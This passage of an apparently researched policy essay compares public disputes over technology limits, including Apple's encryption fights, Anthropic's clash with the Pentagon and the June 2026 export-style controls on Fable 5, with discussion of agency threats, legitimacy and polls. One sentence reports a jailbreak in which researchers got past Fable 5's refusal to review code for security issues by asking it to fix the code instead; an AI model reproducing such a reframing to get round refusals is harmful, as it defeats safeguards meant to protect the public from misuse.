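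In January 2025 Apple reportedly received such a notice about Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional iCloud setting that keeps the keys to most of a user's data only on the user's devices. The Washington Post broke the story on February 7 and reported that the notice covered users worldwide. A later court filing obtained by Computer Weekly described an order covering all iCloud data, not only data under ADP. The filing was based on "assumed facts", which let the parties argue the law without confirming what the order contained.

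Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain that month. It told customers in a notice that it had never built a backdoor and never would. New users could no longer choose end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including photos and device backups, but iMessage and health data remained end-to-end encrypted. Apple could not turn ADP off for people who already had it, and as of November 2026 it had not set a deadline for them to turn it off themselves, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). It is unclear whether withdrawing ADP was defiance or compliance. The withdrawal gave British police what they probably wanted from British accounts, but not the worldwide access described in the press reports.

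The United States objected quickly. President Trump compared the demand to something "you hear about with China", according to *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025). In August Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the Home Office reportedly issued a second notice in September, covering only British users, and officials told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing them. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that Apple's legal challenge to the first notice ended in October because of a "change in circumstances". Although American pressure had protected American users, British users still could not turn on ADP.

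Campaigners rejected the narrower notice. The EFF (2025) wrote that limiting the order to British users "doesn't make it any better", and Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* argued that weaker encryption for some users creates openings that hackers will exploit. This is a strong argument against building a new way into ADP, but it is weaker if Apple can comply just by not offering ADP in Britain, because users elsewhere then keep their protection.

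Much of the litigation so far has been about secrecy. The government first asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases, not to list a hearing publicly. The judges refused in March 2025 and named the parties in April. But in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a freedom-of-information decision from February, the Information Commissioner's Office allowed the Home Office to neither confirm nor deny that it held information about a notice.

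Apple brought a new claim in July 2026. On November 19 the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice, ruling that the government had not shown that confirming this would damage national security. Crane (2026) explained in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* that the judges inferred the government had already undermined its own policy by authorizing press briefings and letting Apple brief American officials. Schneier (2026) commented in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* that "we all kind of knew this".

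The notice's contents are still secret, and nobody has ruled on whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). If the second notice does date from September 2025, it will expire a few months after that hearing unless the Home Secretary renews or extends it.

Britain therefore already had a standard, but it did not prevent a public dispute. The Act specifies who may issue a notice and what they must consider, but not whether a company may offer encryption that it cannot undo. Because notices are secret, no company could learn the answer from an earlier case. The tribunal has at least found a way to handle secret evidence. It excluded Apple and the campaigners from part of the September hearing and had a lawyer argue for their interests in their absence.

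### How similar is the Pentagon dispute?

In both of Apple's disputes, as in the Pentagon's with Anthropic, a company resisted a demand that officials considered lawful and necessary for security. Officials also gave much the same answer about who should decide. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British government spokesperson as saying that such decisions belong to elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The last part fits Hegseth's position too, but he could less easily have appealed to the authority of judges, because none had reviewed his decision when he announced it.

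Apple's disputes with the FBI and the Home Office were about government demands, not the conditions of a sale. The FBI wanted Apple to make something new, and the Home Office wanted access to other people's data, so Apple could say it was keeping a promise to its customers. In the February dispute, the Pentagon was the customer, and Anthropic was trying to restrict what the Pentagon did to other people. Either side can normally walk away from such a contract, whereas Apple could not refuse to deal with a court.

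The two disputes would have been much more alike if Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The government would then have been forcing a company to supply a version of its product that the company objected to making, which would have reopened the questions left unresolved in 2016. The FBI also dropped its case once it had another way into the phone, whereas the Pentagon went ahead with its designation of Anthropic after signing with OpenAI.

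Apple and the critics of Clipper could support their technical claims better than Anthropic could. Blaze could demonstrate the flaw he found with a card and a computer, and the government had to concede it. Nobody disputes that Apple cannot read data for which it holds no key. There is good evidence that a spare key could end up in the wrong hands, though no mathematical proof that every one will. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

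Anthropic's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons was a judgment about one generation of models. Tests could measure how often a model makes mistakes, but someone would still have to decide how many are too many, and the next model might make fewer. An official could therefore reject Anthropic's conclusion without getting any fact wrong, which was much harder to do with Blaze's result. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was about the law and would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

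Even firm technical arguments did not settle the encryption disputes by themselves. The Clipper chip would probably have failed on cost alone, the export rules changed when American companies were losing sales, and British users lost access to Apple's Advanced Data Protection although nobody had found anything wrong with it.

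## Is public dispute faster than rule-making?

Anthropic switched off two models within five hours of the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026. The FCC adopted a test for telephone equipment 27 years after the first complaint about the Hush-A-Phone. Comparisons like this one mix up three durations: the time until a limit takes effect, the time until the two sides settle, and the time until there is a general rule that the next company can read.

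### Three durations

The table counts from the event in brackets, and "none" means none by early December 2026.

| Case | Limit takes effect | Dispute settled | General rule exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon (ultimatum, February 24, 2026) | 3 days | Not yet. The first merits judgment came 181 days after the February 27 announcement, the appeal ruling after 210 | None |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Commerce letter, June 12, 2026) | Under 5 hours | 18 days | None published |
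| Thalidomide (application, September 1960) | Already in force | 18 months | 25 months |
| AIDS drugs (ACT UP's founding, March 1987) | Already in force, first relaxed after 2 months | No clear date | 5 years 9 months |
| Elevidys (FDA request, July 18, 2025) | 3 days | 10 days for patients who can walk, 119 for the others | Already existed |
| Telephone attachments (Hush-A-Phone complaint, 1948) | Already in force | 8 years for the Hush-A-Phone | 27 years |
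| 5G near airports (FAA warning, November 2, 2021) | 2 days | 11 weeks | 18 months |
| Encryption exports (Bernstein's lawsuit, 1995) | Already in force | 8 years | 5 years |
| Apple and the FBI (court order, February 16, 2016) | Never | 41 days | None |
| Apple and Britain (secret notice, January 2025) | About a month | Not yet, with a full hearing expected in 2027 | A 2016 law that leaves the main question open |
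| Ordinary rule: aircraft altimeters (proposal, January 2023) | 6 months | With the rule | 4 months |
| Ordinary rule: US ban on small magnet sets (proposal, September 2012) | 2 years 7 months | About 10 years, because a court struck down the first version | 2 years |
| Ordinary rule: EU AI Act (proposal, April 2021) | 3 years 9 months for the first bans | Not yet | 3 years 3 months |

Disputes are the quickest way to get a new limit into force. In four of the ten disputes, it took three days or less. Five of the disputes led to a general rule, but that took between 18 months and 27 years. The comparison is a little unfair to disputes, because the time for an ordinary rule is counted from its proposal, when the agency has already done much of its work. The ten disputes are also famous ones, and a dispute that quickly produced a sensible rule would have attracted less attention.

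How long a dispute took to settle depended mostly on who could end it. The FDA and the Commerce Department could each lift their own limit, and did so within three weeks. Courts were slower, although Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction 27 days after the Pentagon's announcement.

Publicity doesn't explain why the limits took effect so quickly, since Lutnick's letter was private and he relied on powers his department already had. Publicity probably did more to speed up decisions that officials had been putting off. Congress passed the 1962 drug law within three months of the Washington Post's article about Kelsey, after Kefauver had spent more than two years on hearings. The FDA had known about the third Sarepta death for two weeks, and it asked the company to stop shipments the day after the public found out.

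Rule-making can also be quick. The FAA issued its first orders on 5G and landings 35 days after its warning, without waiting for public comments, and it later wrote the permanent altimeter rule in about four months. Agencies finished the framework under the June 2026 executive order in 60 days, but outsiders can't read it, so it doesn't tell them what to expect.

The EU AI Act shows how slow rule-making can be. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the Act was still being negotiated, and legislators had to add some. Those rules applied from August 2025. Many of the rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

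### Wu's defence of threats

The law professor Tim Wu made the best-known case for acting without a rule in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that threats suit an industry under "high uncertainty", where the facts are "highly unclear and evolving", for example after someone invents a new technology or business model. He thought threats were much harder to justify in a settled industry.

Brito's *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law* (2014) sets out Wu's case for agency threats in detail before attacking it. These threats are warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which officials tell a company that they may act against something it is doing or planning. In Wu's view, an agency without this option has to make law or do nothing. If it makes law, it fixes a long-lasting rule on poor evidence and then faces years of litigation, but if it does nothing, industry practices may become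 fixed before the public has any say. A threat works quickly, and the agency can usually withdraw it. A company that disagrees can refuse to comply, and the agency must then take formal action, which Wu considers an important check.

In one of Wu's two main examples, the Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to retailers because it suspected that clothes sold as bamboo were really rayon. In the other, Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave a 2004 speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including their customers' freedom to use the applications they chose. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. In less than a month, the company promised to follow Powell's principles and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing.

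Both examples are weaker than they first appear. Wu wrote that the bamboo letters led to formal action against manufacturers, but Brito found that the FTC had charged four manufacturers in August 2009 and written to 78 retailers the following January. The letters therefore publicised formal enforcement that had already happened, which is a much less controversial use of a threat. The FCC did not adopt binding internet rules until 2010, six years after Powell's speech. By then it had held an inquiry and lost a court case over an attempt to enforce its principles informally. But a court struck down most of the formal rules in 2014, which is a point in Wu's favour.

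### Brito's reply

Brito, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, said Wu posed a false dilemma. An agency that lacks facts can investigate, hold workshops, or open a rule-making and drop it later, and American law already allows emergency rules. He also argued that uncertainty counts against Wu's position, because an agency that doesn't know enough to write a good rule doesn't know enough to make a good threat either.

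Brito's other objections are about accountability. Rule-making procedures restrain officials who are mistaken or don't serve the public, but Wu's approach relies on what Wu called "faith" that agencies will represent the public well. Brito also argues that threats meant to deal with uncertainty would create more of it, and he quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wanted governments bound by rules "fixed and announced beforehand" so that people could plan their lives.

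Brito's evidence is the story of Buckyballs, small magnetic balls that a company sold as a desk toy for adults. Some children swallowed them and needed surgery. In July 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) demanded that the company stop selling them, gave it two weeks to respond, and began contacting its retailers. The company submitted a plan on the day of the deadline, and the CPSC filed a formal complaint the next morning. Major retailers had stopped selling the product, and the company closed in December, before anyone ruled on whether the magnets were unsafe.

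This is good evidence that a threat can do permanent damage before any hearing, but weaker evidence that the CPSC was wrong. Much of the account comes from the company's founder, and the CPSC had spent two years on labels, a recall and public warnings before it made its demand. Brito cites 22 alleged injuries, about one per 100,000 sets. That rate is low, but surgery on a child is also hard to reverse. The CPSC banned such magnets by a formal rule in 2014. A federal appeals court found the evidence inadequate and struck the rule down two years later, and the agency adopted a new one in 2022.

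One or two stories on each side can't establish how often threats go wrong. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) draws on much wider research, covering industries from Swedish textiles to American hedge funds, and reports that threats often change what companies do. That supports Wu on speed, but a company can comply quickly with a bad demand. Álvarez Ugarte also notes that many threats are made in private, so researchers are likely to miss some that failed or did harm.

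*Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) offers a better test because it compares two agencies over a longer period. The FDA approached computerized medical devices much as Wu recommends, then left its informal policy in place for decades while computers changed greatly. The FCC turned its threats about the internet into binding rules. Cortez concludes that an agency may start with threats but should soon replace them with something legally binding, though the FCC took six years to do so.

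Only some of the 2026 measures were threats in Wu's sense. The request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 was one, and so was Hegseth's ultimatum until the deadline passed. But the Commerce letter was an order with penalties attached. Anthropic could not ignore it and wait for the department to prove its case, so it lacked the check Wu relied on.

### What a wrong limit costs while it lasts

Officials who hear about a possible danger can impose a limit immediately or first spend *t* days finding out whether the danger is real. Let *p* be the probability that it is real and *H* the harm per day if it is real and nobody acts. Let *C* be the daily cost of an unnecessary limit, and *D* the number of days before someone lifts it. Waiting then has an expected cost of *pHt*, and acting immediately has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*CD*. Acting immediately is better if

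*p*/(1 − *p*) > *CD*/(*Ht*).

Suppose that an investigation would take 3 days and a mistaken limit would last 18, as long as the June controls did.

| Harm per day compared with cost per day | Days a mistaken limit lasts | Act immediately if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18 | 86% |
| Equal | 3 | 50% |
| 100 times as large | 18 | 6% |

The bottom row shows why officials who fear a catastrophe may reasonably act on weak evidence. The middle row shows why it helps to be able to lift a limit quickly, since officials who can correct a mistake in days need less certainty before they act.

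A three-day investigation might have been enough to assess the June jailbreak itself. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues, and that the Amazon researchers got around the refusal by asking it to fix the code. Government testers could have quickly repeated Anthropic's comparison with other models, but they would have needed longer to find out whether this small gap pointed to a larger one.

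The main documented harm from the shutdown was that customers lost access to the models. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, including the day it took to restore. Anthropic said it was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but the company's other models stayed available, so most customers lost an improvement and could still use Claude. Mythos 5 was unavailable for two weeks before the government cleared it for over 100 American institutions, by 9to5Mac's count.

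About 100 security professionals argued in an open letter on June 15 that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". They know the field and their argument is plausible, but it is a judgment about risk, and they did not identify an attack that succeeded because a defender lacked Fable 5. The government has not identified an attack that the controls prevented either, so the public evidence that the controls helped is no stronger.

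Some problems continued after access returned. When the new classifier blocks a harmless request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, Free Press Journal reports. Other companies also had new work to consider. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

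The financial damage is unclear. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus listed lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation as possible results of government actions. Companies include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one doesn't measure what the June controls cost.

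Most of this harm fell on people who had no part in the decision. If the limit was a mistake, much of the harm fell on customers and defenders, and if lifting it was a mistake, the harm will fall on victims of cyberattacks. The Commerce Department directly suffers little from either mistake, so it has less reason to get the balance right than its critics or Anthropic's customers would like.

Lutnick lifted the controls after eighteen days, which is quick compared with most of these disputes, but not because he had concluded that they were a mistake. In his post announcing their end, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, he dated the review to "the past two weeks". Much of the analysis therefore came after the restriction began, and Anthropic had changed its product by the time it ended. A settlement like that can end a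 dispute quickly without showing whether the limit was right.

### Does fast AI progress strengthen Wu's case?

In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the figure roughly indicates how quickly hacking ability might grow but is a poor guide to other risks, such as surveillance.

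If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow by about 12 percent during the June controls, about threefold in the 181 days before the first Pentagon judgment, and about 22-fold during the 16-month delay that the European Commission proposed.

These figures support Wu's worry about writing detailed rules too early. A capability threshold could be out of date before a normal rule-making ended, and waiting could be harmful if the next model were much more dangerous. But a limit imposed by letter goes out of date just as quickly. The June controls named two models, so they would not have covered a competitor's model with the same abilities a few months later, and officials would have had to send another letter.

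Wu also assumes that an industry eventually settles down. If AI keeps improving this fast, the "high uncertainty" may never end, and a method he defended for an industry's early years could become permanent. Cortez's account of the FDA and medical software is a warning about this, since rapid change in computing made the FDA's informal policy obsolete rather than more flexible.

Fast progress is therefore a better argument for letting officials act quickly than for letting them act without a rule. The need to give reasons, or to answer a company's objections within a week, doesn't change when models improve. Cortez suggests that agencies worried about regulating too early could experiment with "timing rules", and one such rule would be an expiry date on each limit. For AI, the date would have to be close, because at METR's rate time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in the two years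 that one of Britain's secret notices lasts.

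## Who has the right to set the limit?

Someone can set a limit in time without having the right to set it. Political theorists call that right legitimacy. Roughly, a decision is legitimate if the people who dislike it still have good reason to accept it.

### Three tests of legitimacy

Two of the usual tests of legitimacy come from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. A decision has input legitimacy if the people it affects had a say, mainly by electing those who made it. It has output legitimacy if it solves the problem. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* connects these tests to Abraham Lincoln's phrases about government "by the people" and "for the people".

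Schmidt adds a test for what happens in between, which she calls throughput legitimacy. It covers whether the process is competent, accountable, transparent and open to the groups with a stake in the result. The American psychologist Tom Tyler studied something similar from the point of view of people subject to authority. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, many of whom had dealt with the police or the courts. Their acceptance of an authority depended more on whether they thought it had treated them fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted. They cared about being able to state their case, and about whether the official seemed neutral, respectful and honest.

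Schmidt thinks good results can partly make up for a lack of participation, and participation can partly make up for poor results. A good procedure can't make up for a bad policy, but a biased or incompetent procedure discredits everything else, even a good policy. She was writing about the European Union, but her argument doesn't depend on anything specific to Europe.

### Four claims to the final say

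Hegseth held that elected governments, not companies, should decide military questions. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and soldiers answer to a chain of command that ends with an elected civilian. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) criticizes the Pentagon's methods but accepts this principle. Rozenshtein points out that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. A commentary in The Washington Times (2026) added that Anthropic had sought the Pentagon's business and only later seemed to regret what came with it.

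The best objection is that voters can hold a president responsible only for what they know about, and much of the military's use of AI is secret. "Any lawful use" also depends on who decides what is lawful. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues consider this the most fundamental question in the dispute, because few laws deal specifically with military AI and the United States has opposed new ones.

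Amodei's refusal relied on a different principle, that a company doesn't have to sell what it thinks is unsafe. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) makes the general case that the military decides what it wants to buy, companies decide what they will sell and on what conditions, and neither is wrong to hold out. Some robot makers, for example, have pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots. The customer can still go elsewhere, so a refusal like this isn't a veto.

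But a company can change its limits without asking anyone. On February 24, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Dorsey and colleagues describe as weaker and more vaguely worded. That policy was separate from the two limits in dispute, but Anthropic could have rewritten those just as easily. Dorsey and colleagues also call the two limits "quite minimal". The surveillance limit protected only Americans, and the weapons limit might have allowed Claude to help select targets for weapons that were not fully autonomous.

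Rozenshtein imagines the same dispute under another president, with xAI, which makes the Grok models, refusing to let a future administration use them to process asylum claims or enforce civil rights. Many people who sided with Anthropic would want that administration to be able to drop xAI. Rozenshtein would let the administration drop xAI and let xAI keep its conditions, as long as neither could force the other to do business.

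Rozenshtein and Castro both conclude that Congress should set the rules. Its members are elected and debate in public, and a statute would bind every supplier and outlast the administration. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, and what companies must or must not build into them. But when Rozenshtein wrote in February, Congress had required some reports and set up some oversight structures but had passed no substantive rules on military uses of AI. Waiting for Congress meant accepting "any lawful use" in the meantime. A statute would also need interpreting, and the Pentagon's lawyers would still be the first to apply it to a secret programme.

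The remaining claim is that publicity is itself a democratic check. Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, made the classic case for it in 1913, when he recommended publicity as a remedy for industrial abuses and wrote that sunlight is "said to be the best of disinfectants". OpenAI's Pentagon agreement is the best evidence for the claim in the 2026 disputes. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. By March 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced new limits on surveillance. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, attributes the change to this backlash, not to any formal review.

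However, the people who applied this pressure were unrepresentative of the public. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) found that, the day after the ultimatum, 56 percent of adults had heard "not much" or nothing about the dispute. Even those who had followed it closely couldn't read OpenAI's full contract. Publicity also makes it harder for each side to back down.

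### Regulation by contract

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls the American approach to military AI "regulation by contract". She argues that contracts are a poor way to settle questions about surveillance and lethal weapons.

A contract binds only those who sign it, so the Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's limits on any task it could give to another company's model. A statute would have applied to both companies.

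Contracts are also hard for outsiders to inspect. OpenAI did not say what legal form its agreement took, and the form determines what happens in a dispute. An ordinary federal contract comes with standard clauses and a statutory process for resolving disputes. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was an "other transaction", a looser arrangement in which the parties have only the protections they negotiate. If the military uses a model through another company's platform, as it did with Claude through Palantir, some important terms may be in a private contract between the two companies.

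The government also usually interprets the terms first. A contractor that thinks the government is breaking an ordinary federal contract must normally keep working and seek compensation later, perhaps years after the disputed use. OpenAI's amended terms state that, "consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon may not intentionally use the company's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman worries about the word "intentionally". If an analyst used the system to map a foreign network and it also produced files on Americans, the Pentagon could say that nobody had intended to watch them.

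OpenAI's main answer is technical. It says it runs the models on its own cloud system, can update the software that blocks forbidden uses, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. Tillipman thinks these controls may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because they can stop misuse before it happens. But Hegseth told officials in his January memorandum to choose models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. It is unclear which side would prevail if OpenAI's software blocked a lawful use.

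A supplier could end the contract only after the misuse had occurred, and might not be able to even then. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before the military had a replacement.

Defenders of the practice can reply, as Castro does, that buyers and sellers have always set terms. Aerospace and cybersecurity companies routinely attach safety standards and operating limits to what they sell. Contracts can also change quickly. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended theirs within days, and Congress could hardly have amended a law that fast.

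This reply works well when the people who made a bad bargain bear its results. A contract about surveillance mostly affects people who have never seen it and can't renegotiate it or take their business elsewhere. Castro himself doesn't think contracts are enough here. He wrote that limits on military AI belong in "statute and doctrine". The federal government is also an unusual customer because it can cancel an ordinary contract for its own convenience or order changes to the work.

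Contract terms can also become general rules. The General Services Administration has drafted a clause for civilian agencies that would stop AI systems from refusing requests based on the supplier's own policies. If the agency put the clause in all its AI contracts, it would work much like a regulation for any company that wants federal business. People could at least read the draft before it took effect, unlike the terms that Michael and Amodei were trading by email.

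### When does persuasion become coercion?

American officials may criticize a company, argue with it and ask it for favours. The First Amendment restricts them when they use threats to silence someone, even if they never issue a formal order.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. The commission had no power to ban a book, but a distributor stopped selling the listed titles anyway. The Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional.

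The Court reaffirmed this in 2024. Maria Vullo, who regulated banks and insurers in New York, had urged them to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. The NRA also alleged that she had privately offered to go easy on an insurer if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In *National Rifle Association of America, Petitioner v. Maria T. Vullo*, Justice Sotomayor (2024) wrote for a unanimous Court that officials may not coerce private parties to suppress views the government dislikes. The Court said the NRA had to plausibly allege conduct that a reasonable person would take, in context, as "a threat of adverse government action in order to punish or suppress speech". It found that the NRA had done so and let the lawsuit continue.

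The Congressional Research Service lists four factors that several appeals courts use to tell persuasion from coercion:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the listener
- whether the listener took the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

Justice Neil Gorsuch stressed in the NRA case that these are only "guideposts", as SCOTUSblog reported.

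*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided less than a month later, shows how hard it can be to get that far. Two states and several social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. Howe reports in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that the Court threw the case out, six to three, because the plaintiffs had shown no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts. The plaintiffs also wanted a court order covering future conduct, so past removals mattered only as evidence that more were likely.

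Someone who sues over this kind of pressure therefore has to prove a threat, show that its purpose was to punish or suppress speech, and trace their own injury to it. If they want a court to stop the pressure, they must also show that the injury is likely to continue or recur.

Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic would count as a threat on all four factors. Its purpose is harder to judge, because he was demanding a contract term and the two courts disagreed about whether the government had also punished Anthropic for its speech. His announcement that military contractors must stop dealing with Anthropic looks more like the NRA case, because he too was using his power over other companies to isolate an organization he had criticized.

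The request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 would be much harder to challenge. Officials apparently mentioned no penalty, although OpenAI had just watched the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5. OpenAI would also have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech. A customer who lost access could cite OpenAI's statement that it was acting at the government's request, which is better evidence of a link to the government than the plaintiffs had in *Murthy*. But a delay of a few weeks would probably end before a court could rule. Jawboning law mainly protects speakers, so it offers little help to a company that delays a product because it is afraid to refuse.

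### Whom does the public trust?

Pollsters asked Americans several versions of this question in 2026, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. Morning Consult did its poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank where Castro works. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) followed in March, and Verasight did the fieldwork for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) while Fable 5 was offline. Quotation marks in the table show exact wording.

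| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, February 25, 1,976 adults | Should AI companies be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, or have to give the military full access? | Allowed to restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| The same poll | Whom do you trust most on AI decisions? | Independent review board 22%, military 14%, AI companies 14%, not sure 25% |
| Change Research, March 8–12, 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if an AI company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes? | Company decides 42%, they compromise 23%, military may use it anyway 17% |
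| Verasight, June 18–19, 1,690 adults | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
| The same poll | Which view of safety disputes between the government and AI companies is closest to yours? | Government has final say 49%, companies have final say 15%, not sure 35% |

More people sided with the company in February and March, and more sided with the government in June. Respondents may have preferred whichever side wanted the stricter limit, which was Anthropic in the first dispute and the Commerce Department in the second. But the questions were also worded differently. The earlier polls asked about "the military" and the later one about "the government". In its last question, Verasight gave a reason for letting companies decide, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", and none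 for letting the government decide. That might have pushed answers in either direction.

Party loyalty mattered most when the question named people. When Change Research described the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth, 78 percent of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 62 percent of Republicans sided with Hegseth. But Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that when people were asked who should generally have the final say, 53 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans chose the government. Wanting the government to decide doesn't mean trusting it to decide well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February, Democrats were more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI.

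Independent experts came first when polls offered them as an option. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October report that doesn't give its sample size, people picked the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts got 48 percent, a new federal agency similar to the FDA got 33 percent, and AI companies got 21 percent. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over, which YouGov conducted in late 2025, before either dispute. When asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 43 percent chose independent experts, 20 percent the federal government and 15 percent AI companies. Anthropic had a stake in the subject, but the result is unflattering to AI companies, including Anthropic.

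Politicians also did badly in a September poll of 2,140 adults, which Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In that poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either party. In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

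Polls show what people would accept, not who has the right to decide. They are also weak evidence about the details, since more than half of Verasight's respondents did not feel they knew enough to choose between the government and Anthropic. Yet independent experts, the most trusted group, had no deciding role in either dispute.

### How the two disputes score

| Test | Pentagon dispute | Release dispute |
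|---|---|---|
| Did those affected have a say? | Partly | Very little |
| Was the procedure fair and open? | No at first, partly once courts were involved | No |
| Were the results good? | Poor so far | Mixed |

In the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth was carrying out a published policy for an elected president, whom voters could hold responsible for it. Employees and customers also had enough influence to change OpenAI's contract. But Congress had not voted on either disputed use, and foreigners who might face autonomous weapons or mass surveillance had no vote.

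Lutnick also worked for an elected president, but the only outsiders known to have reached officials before his June letter were Amazon and at least five other companies. Fable 5's customers and the security professionals who used it could object only after they lost it. A week later, 81 percent of Verasight's respondents supported letting the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". This shows broad support for the power Lutnick claimed, but less clearly for how he used it, because the government had not published any such finding.

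Hegseth's procedure lacked the two things Tyler's interviewees cared about most, a chance to state their case and a neutral decision-maker. Anthropic got no formal chance to answer before the designation, and the official who assessed the risk was also the one negotiating with the company. The lawsuits partly corrected this. Judges in two courts heard both sides and published their reasons, including a dissent, but by then the exclusion had been in force for months.

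The June procedure had no such second stage. Lutnick sent a private letter on a few hours' notice, gave no technical evidence, and ended the controls after private talks. The emergency may excuse the short notice, but not the lack of an explanation afterwards. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes similar complaints that the government's wider review of new models had no written standards and no appeal.

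The results of the Pentagon dispute were poor because neither side got what it said it needed. A week before the ban, Rozenshtein predicted that Anthropic's refusal could not constrain the government, which would buy AI from someone else. The government did so, and the two limits therefore protect nobody from the Pentagon's use of other models. The Pentagon lost a model that Hegseth had praised, and its contractors still don't know exactly how far the exclusion reaches. OpenAI's amended clause is a gain, but its value depends on how the Pentagon interprets "intentionally".

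The June results were better. Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards and promised the government more help with testing, although customers lost access to the model for 19 days over a jailbreak that was probably minor. If Schmidt is right, the poor procedure also reduces the value of these gains, because people who think the shutdown was arbitrary have little reason to trust the approval that ended it. When he lifted the controls, Lutnick could have published a short account of what his department had tested. There was no emergency by then, and it would not have delayed anything.

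## Does public dispute prevent or encourage regulatory capture?

Private talks ended the June controls, so outsiders can't tell how much of the settlement served the public and how much served Anthropic or the administration. Bargains like this raise suspicion of regulatory capture, in which a firm steers regulation toward its own interests instead of the public's. A public dispute might prevent capture by making the bargaining visible, but it might also give labs and officials new ways to use each other.

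### How to prove capture

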